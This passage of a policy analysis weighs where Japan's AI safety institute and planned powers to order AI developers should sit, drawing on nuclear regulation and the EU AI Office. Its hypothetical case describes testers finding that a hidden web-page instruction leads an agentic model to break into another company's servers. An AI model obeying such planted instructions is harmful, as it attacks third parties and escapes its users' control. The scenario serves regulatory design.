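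Commerce is a defensible choice because NIST, which is part of the department, already employs people who test models. A new agency would need years to recruit its own, as the NRA's staffing troubles suggest. Congress could keep the regulator in the department and still give its head a fixed term, limit the grounds for dismissal and forbid the secretary to overrule a safety decision. It gave the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau similar protections inside the Federal Reserve. The choice of department will matter less if the final text includes such protections.

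### The EU AI Office

The European Union already has an AI regulator inside a department that promotes the industry. The Commission set up the AI Office in early 2024 within its digital department, which also pays for supercomputers that start-ups can use to train models and encourages European companies to adopt AI. The office regulates general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots and agents, while national authorities enforce much of the EU's AI Act. Araujo and colleagues' description of the office as regulating the whole AI market is therefore too broad.

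Its powers there go well beyond those of any institute in Britain, the United States or Japan. It can demand documents from a developer and evaluate a model itself. The Commission can order a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw a model from the market, and can fine it up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The act set August 2026 as the start date for these enforcement powers, so the office has had only a few months to show how it will use them.

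The AI Office closely resembles NISA in several respects. Like NISA's staff, its staff examine products while the legal power lies above them, with the Commission, whose members are also responsible for Europe's competitiveness. The Commission also has more say over new laws than METI had. Normally only the Commission can propose changes to EU law, and in November 2025 it proposed postponing the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses by up to 16 months, as part of a package meant to reduce the burden on business. The AI Office does not enforce most of those rules, and there was a respectable reason for the delay, because the technical standards that companies needed were late. But the Commission can still ask legislators to relax the obligations of the AI developers it supervises.

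The AI Office is worse placed than NISA in that its director has promotional targets of her own to meet, even without pressure from above. NISA's functions all concerned safety, whereas the AI Office has had units for innovation and for research in AI and robotics alongside the safety unit that Araujo and colleagues mention.

The EU's AI Office is better protected in other respects. The AI Act is a statute, so the Commission cannot change it by itself, and no commissioner can do by announcement what Kyle and Lutnick did. The act also creates a scientific panel of experts, who must be independent of AI developers. The panel can formally alert the office to a model that it thinks poses a serious risk. Japan lost this kind of second opinion when the NRA absorbed the Nuclear Safety Commission. However, the European Commission chooses the panel's members and does not have to agree with them. A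 developer or a member state can take the Commission to court, which makes its reasons easier to examine.

The Commission's motives also differ from METI's. METI wanted Japanese power companies to run Japanese reactors. Most of the largest AI developers that the AI Office supervises are American, so a Commission that wants European AI to flourish has no obvious reason to be lenient with them and might even be tempted to be too harsh. Pressure for leniency could come from the US government, which objects to European rules on American technology companies, or from European businesses that depend on American models. The Commission would have the same incentive as METI if the office found a serious fault in a model from a European developer that the Commission had helped with public computing power. The office's handling of an early case like this would reveal more about its independence than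 fines on American companies would.

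## Where Japan's planned powers over AI developers could sit

Japan's government is drafting a bill that would let it order providers of the most capable AI systems to make those systems safer, and punish providers that disobey. The bill would also give J-AISI a larger role. The working group behind the bill has not named the minister or agency that would issue the orders, so Japan can still settle who should hold this power before an accident, which it failed to do with nuclear power.

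### The AI law of 2025

The bill would amend a law to promote AI that parliament passed on 28 May 2025 and that took full effect that September. The Cabinet Office said the law was needed because Japan had fallen behind in developing and using AI and many people worried about the risks. According to a Cabinet Office summary, the law's purpose is to improve people's lives and develop the economy. Its principles include making Japan more competitive internationally.

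The law created the AI Strategy Headquarters. The prime minister leads it, and every cabinet minister is a member, including the METI and health ministers. The headquarters is responsible for the national AI plan and can ask other public bodies to cooperate.

The government's main tool for dealing with harm is Article 16, under which it collects information on AI and analyses cases where improper development or use of AI has violated people's rights or interests. It can then give businesses guidance, advice and information, or take "other necessary measures". Article 7 requires businesses that use AI to cooperate with government policy. Neither article carries a penalty, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞.

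J-AISI already has a role in this system. In March 2026, a Cabinet Office official presented slides showing the institute's evaluations of AI models feeding into Article 16 inquiries, which help ministries revise their guidelines. The Cabinet Office's April plan for the institute adds technical support on deepfakes, copyright infringement and discrimination in hiring.

The system depends on companies' willingness to answer. In November 2026, a Cabinet Office working group on the law disclosed that some companies had not cooperated with an inquiry under Article 16. It did not name the companies or the inquiry, as 日本時事新聞 pointed out. The companies may have refused outright or held back only a few trade secrets, so it is hard to tell from the disclosure how serious the problem was. But it does show that a company can ignore the duty to cooperate without legal consequences. NISA, by contrast,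 had the power to demand a report in the TEPCO records case but waited too long to use it.

The working group had already discussed the article's limits at its first meeting, on 28 October. According to the minutes, which don't name speakers, one member said that voluntary information-gathering worked in some cases but not others, and that it might be time to require certain disclosures by law. Another noted that Article 16 deals with violations that have already happened, and asked whether the state could demand a report when harm was only likely. This is a serious gap for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. A third comment was that the laws on particular industries mostly regulate how people use AI, so nothing governs the development of models or experiments with them.

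### What the November outline would change

The working group has seven members. Its chair is George Shishido, a law professor at the University of Tokyo, and the others include the chief executive of the AI company ABEJA and a representative of Keidanren, Japan's main business federation. On 11 November it heard from six companies and discussed a first draft. A week later it circulated an outline with five matters for the law to cover:

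- a duty on providers to take measures against certain AI risks;
- a duty to report serious harm, and to answer when the state asks for a report;
- the state's power to recommend safety measures and to order them;
- penalties for breaching the reporting duty or disobeying an order;
- a larger role for J-AISI.

The last item was new. On 11 November J-AISI's role had only been a question for discussion.

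The duties would apply to a narrow group of providers. The working group rejected a general law on AI risks and concentrated on cyberattacks, on terrorism with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons, and on AI that behaves unexpectedly and causes serious disruption. A provider would be covered if its AI was capable enough to play a central part in such harm and people in Japan used it to a certain extent. The same terms would apply to foreign providers. Companies that only build another provider's model into their own products would probably have lighter duties or none, and Kyodo reported that people who only use AI would face no penalties.

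The working group has not yet decided how capable a model must be for the law to cover its developer. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took at least 10^25 calculations, while California's threshold is 10^26. One member objected to relying on computation alone, because developers will need less and less of it to achieve the same abilities, and wanted tests of what a model can do to count as well. If that view prevails, somebody will have to run the tests that determine which companies the law covers, and J-AISI is the obvious candidate.

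According to Kyodo, providers would have to, for example, make their AI refuse questions about how to carry out cyberattacks or produce biological weapons, and prevent it from breaking into other companies' servers on its own. If the government found a company's measures inadequate, it would first recommend improvements. If the company ignored the recommendation, the government would issue an order, and only disobeying the order would lead to a penalty. The working group calls this an indirect penalty, because a company would not be punished for weak safeguards alone.

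The planned powers are much milder than nuclear regulation. A power company needs the NRA's permission to restart a reactor, whereas an AI developer could release a model without permission. The government would have to notice a problem and then act against a product that people were already using or waiting for. NISA was in a similar position with running plants, and whoever holds the new powers will probably feel similar pressure not to intervene.

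The companies got some of what they asked for. Google wanted no obligations before release, and wanted to report only incidents such as those that had caused serious damage in Japan. SB Intuitions, a Japanese developer, asked for limits on what it must report and for rules that also bound foreign competitors. Anthropic's Japanese branch supported binding rules for the most advanced developers, including a risk report every six months, and wanted other countries to accept the same evaluation. The outline protects trade secrets, avoids duplicate reporting and includes foreign providers. But it also lets the government collect information before serious harm happens, which goes further than Google wanted. The overlap between the companies' requests and the outline is therefore weak evidence of undue influence. It is also incomplete, because the submissions of OpenAI and Sakana AI, another Japanese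 developer, are confidential.

On 27 November the government's AI strategy panel, to which the working group reports, outlined the draft bill. The government wants to finalise it early and submit it to parliament, according to *Japan to revise AI law to introduce penalties* (2026), a Jiji report in Tuoi Tre News. Kyodo had reported earlier that the government planned to publish its overall reform plan by the end of the year. *Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth* (Faisal, 2026) adds that the bill would allow on-site inspections, fines of up to 100 million yen for businesses and up to a year in prison for individuals, and would go to the parliamentary session that opens in January 2027. Neither Jiji nor Kyodo reported these penalties, so they are less certain than the rest, but they are plausible because Japan's data protection law sets the same maximums for disobeying an order.

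### Who would give the orders

The working group's outline gives "the state" the power to issue recommendations and orders, and the reports on the later version refer only to the government. The prime minister seems the most likely choice, because the Cabinet Office administers the AI law and the prime minister is the legal head of that office. But the bill could instead name METI's minister, several ministers for different industries, or a new commission.

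In October, experts on a separate government council on AI and digital reform asked for clarity about which body would lead on regulation, according to 日本時事新聞's *AI改革会議の初会合議事録、有識者9人の発言判明 AIエージェントの契約や自治体の費用負担* (2026).

J-AISI's position would change even if it never issued an order. To recommend better safeguards, the government has to know that the existing ones are inadequate, and few officials outside J-AISI could judge this. Faisal reports that the institute would make this assessment. NISA's staff did the same kind of work for METI's minister. A lenient evaluation could then keep a company from receiving a recommendation, so the company and its supporters in government would have much more reason to care how J-AISI runs its tests.

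The larger role could also make the tests harder to run. Developers can now show J-AISI an unreleased model without worrying that the result will lead to an order. If results could lead to orders, some developers might share less. The power to demand reports would only partly make up for this, because a report contains what the company has chosen to test and write down, as Chubu Electric's earthquake figures for Hamaoka did. Unless the bill lets J-AISI examine the model itself, the institute could lose some of the access that makes its advice useful.

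### Three possible homes

The government has not published a set of options for J-AISI and the new powers. The three compared here are hypothetical, although official papers support parts of them.

In the first option, J-AISI stays in IPA, and written rules protect its director and findings from METI. Someone else, preferably not METI's minister, issues the orders.

In the second, J-AISI moves to the Cabinet Office, and the prime minister or the minister for AI strategy issues the orders. The Liberal Democratic Party's committee proposed a milder version in December 2025, in which the Cabinet Office would share supervision of J-AISI's work with the ministries that now oversee IPA. In its April plan, the Cabinet Office listed this proposal for further study and noted that it would require a change in the law. Shared supervision would leave METI with some influence, so a full move is the clearer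 comparison.

In the third, an Article 3 commission like the NRA holds the powers and employs J-AISI's testers. Japan already regulates personal data through a commission of this kind. Until 2017, each ministry supervised how companies in its own industries handled the data, and METI was responsible for much of commerce and manufacturing. The Personal Information Protection Commission then took over. Its chair and eight members serve on much the same terms as the NRA's commissioners, and it can demand reports, inspect premises, recommend changes and issue orders. In 2022 it ordered a website to stop showing bankrupt people's names and addresses on a map, and early in 2023 it filed a criminal complaint because the operator had not complied.

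The commission has also dealt with an AI developer, warning OpenAI in June 2023 not to collect sensitive personal data without people's consent. A warning is much weaker than an order, but this one shows that a Japanese commission can raise a concern with a foreign AI company without going through a ministry that wants the company's business.

| | J-AISI stays in IPA, with written protections | J-AISI moves to the Cabinet Office | Article 3 commission |
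|---|---|---|---|
| Orders | METI cannot change a finding but still sets IPA's goals; another office issues legal orders | The same political leaders supervise the testers and decide on orders | Commissioners decide jointly, outside a minister's direction |
| Staff | IPA can set its own pay; many people are on loan from companies and ministries | Civil service pay may put off specialists; officials still come on loan | Commissioners have secure terms; the staff would need their own rules on loans and conflicts of interest |
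| Money | METI passes on the grant and can reward growth | METI loses its hold on the budget, but the Cabinet Office also wants more investment in AI | A separate budget, which the commission must still defend to the finance ministry |
| Contact with companies | METI officials who support developers remain close by; a published log could expose their requests | Company executives advise the same office on AI strategy | The commission can adopt the NRA's rules on meetings, but developers may volunteer less |

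Written protections would be the quickest to introduce, and J-AISI could keep its present staff and partners. But the protections would have to overcome habits such as withholding documents. Since August 2026 a working group at IPA has been revising the list of AI risks in the government's guidelines for business, and IPA has not published the secretariat's papers for any of the group's three meetings, according to 日本時事新聞's *AIリスク見直しのWG、3回の会合で分類案へ 事務局資料は3回とも非公開* (2026). IPA did publish summaries of the discussions. The papers may have contained unfinished ideas that would have confused businesses, but withholding all of them makes it hard to see what the officials proposed and what the experts changed.

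Moving J-AISI from METI to the Cabinet Office would still leave it under a body that promotes AI. The March slides present it as a problem that only 27 percent of individuals in Japan used generative AI in 2024, compared with 70 percent in the United States, and encourage people to start by simply trying it. Cabinet Office slides from July call for AI-driven change across the whole of society. Such promotion is ordinary work for an office in charge of AI strategy, but the staff who would receive J-AISI's warnings would also have to explain why Japan was still behind.

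One committee already deals with both jobs. The AI strategy panel that received the outline on 27 November had spent its October meeting on how AI should transform government, industry and daily life by 2030, according to 日本時事新聞's *政府のAI戦略専門調査会、2030年の「AX」像の試案を提示 AI法改正の議論や指標づくりへ作業部会* (2026). Its papers highlighted low use of generative AI in transport and in health and social care, where only 8.9 percent of workers surveyed said their workplace had adopted it in some form or was testing it. J-AISI's director, Akiko Murakami, sits on the panel. A year earlier, its members included executives of Sakana AI, ABEJA and Sony, according to a Cabinet Office attendance list. Such a panel needs people who build AI, and Murakami can raise safety concerns there. She wrote for the October meeting that adopting AI was a means, not an end. But if the Cabinet Office also decided on orders, its officials would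 be taking strategic advice from companies they might have to discipline.

A commission would best separate regulating AI developers from promoting them, although the separation would not be complete. The Personal Information Protection Commission belongs administratively to the Cabinet Office, and an AI commission might too. The data protection law also lets the privacy commission delegate inspections to the ministries that oversee an industry. An AI commission without enough testers would be tempted to do the same, and METI could then again help examine the companies it supports. The AI commission would therefore need its own testers.

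Whether to create a commission should depend on how much harm a bad decision could do, not on how many companies it would regulate. The law might cover only a handful of AI providers, so a chair, commissioners and a secretariat could seem too expensive. But only about ten companies own nuclear power plants in Japan, and nobody concludes from this that METI should regulate them again. A stronger objection than cost is that a new commission would compete with J-AISI for the same few specialists.

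### A flaw in a subsidised model

A hypothetical case shows how the placements would differ. A Japanese company has trained a model with computing power partly funded by METI's GENIAC programme. Tsuruoka's presentation of the programme cites Japan's growing payments to foreign digital companies, 6.7 trillion yen more than it earned from abroad in 2024, as a reason to build up domestic AI. METI's officials would therefore have a legitimate reason to want the model to succeed.

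The company lets J-AISI test an upgraded model six weeks before releasing it. The model can act as an agent, and the testers find that a hidden instruction on a web page gets it to break into another company's servers in 30 of 100 attempts. The company says the test was unrealistic and a proper fix would take three months. Enough people in Japan use its current model for the law to apply. If this were the company's first model, the law might not apply before release, because the model would not yet have any users in Japan.

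**If J-AISI is still in IPA**, Murakami gets the result first. The company calls its contact at METI, who asks Murakami to repeat the test under more realistic conditions. The request is scientifically fair, but repeating the test could take most of the six weeks. Written protections would have to deal with this kind of delay. They could require J-AISI to send a serious finding within, say, five working days to whoever issues orders, along with METI's written objection, and to send the results of the repeated test later.

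What happens next depends on who decides whether to hold up the release. If it is METI's minister, that person is also responsible for the programme that paid for the model, a conflict much like the one at NISA. If it is the prime minister, METI can argue for the release but cannot approve it. If the terms of the grant allow it, METI could also help by withholding the next payment until the company repairs the model, which might work faster than a recommendation followed by an order. But Murakami would also know that METI will help set IPA's next goals, and a rule about a single finding cannot remove that worry.

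**If J-AISI is in the Cabinet Office**, METI has no authority over the testers or their host. The best argument for the move is speed, because the finding could reach the prime minister within a day, and she could call in METI's minister and the company and settle the matter that afternoon. But she also wants Japanese models and more investment in AI, so she would be weighing the flaw against her own policy, advised by an office that also promotes the use of AI. If she let the release go ahead with a promise to fix the model later, J-AISI's director would have almost no one to appeal to, and the public would learn of the disagreement only if the law required J-AISI to publish it.

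**If a commission holds the powers**, its members ask the company for its test records and vote on whether to recommend holding back the agent functions. METI can write to the commission, and under rules like the NRA's, METI's letter becomes public, except for details that would help an attacker. No commissioner has a project that suffers if the release is late. If the company ignores the recommendation, the commission can order it to delay the release.

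The commission can issue an order only after the company has received a recommendation and had a chance to comply, and a determined company might release the upgrade before then. The Personal Information Protection Commission can skip the recommendation when somebody's important rights are in urgent danger. A member of the AI working group raised the idea of emergency orders in October, but the five items in the November outline do not include them. Without that power, an independent regulator could reach the right decision only after the agent was in use.

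In all three versions, the government knows about the flaw only because the company let J-AISI test the upgrade. A competitor watching the case might decide not to submit its own next model for testing. J-AISI could reduce this risk by giving developers a fixed period to repair a flaw in an unreleased model before it passes the finding on for enforcement, as long as the model stays unreleased. The company in this case could then choose between a three-month delay and an order, and would have less reason to avoid testing next time. To reach companies that are still unwilling to be tested, the bill would need to give J-AISI a right to examine models.

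The conflict of interest would be different with a foreign developer. Jiji thought the government had OpenAI and Anthropic in mind when it drafted the safety duties, and METI has no comparable domestic programme to protect when one of those companies' models fails a test. But the prime minister has asked Anthropic to invest more in Japan. For the companies most likely to come under the law first, moving J-AISI from METI to the Cabinet Office could therefore bring it closer to the source of the conflict.

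### What the bill could settle now

A commission would take time to build. The NRA opened 13 months after the Cabinet decided to take nuclear regulation out of METI, even though it could draw most of its staff from existing bodies. J-AISI could supply a commission with only a few dozen people. If the government waits for a complete commission before it takes any powers, companies can keep ignoring inquiries.

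The bill could start with protections for J-AISI, which has no founding statute. These would matter more than moving the secretariat. The working group wants the law to cover J-AISI's larger role, so the same provisions could give its director a fixed term, limit the grounds for dismissal and require serious findings to go directly to the office that issues orders. They could also bar METI's minister from issuing those orders.

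Parliament could then set a date for deciding whether to transfer the power to issue orders to a commission. The 2025 law already requires the government to review how the law is working and make changes if necessary, but it leaves the timing and the result open. A three-year deadline would give J-AISI time to build up its testing, and by then there would be a record of how ministers had treated its findings. Parliament would then have better evidence for its decision than the example of NISA. The temporary arrangement could still become permanent because everyone has got used to it, so the bill would have to specify what happens if parliament misses the date.
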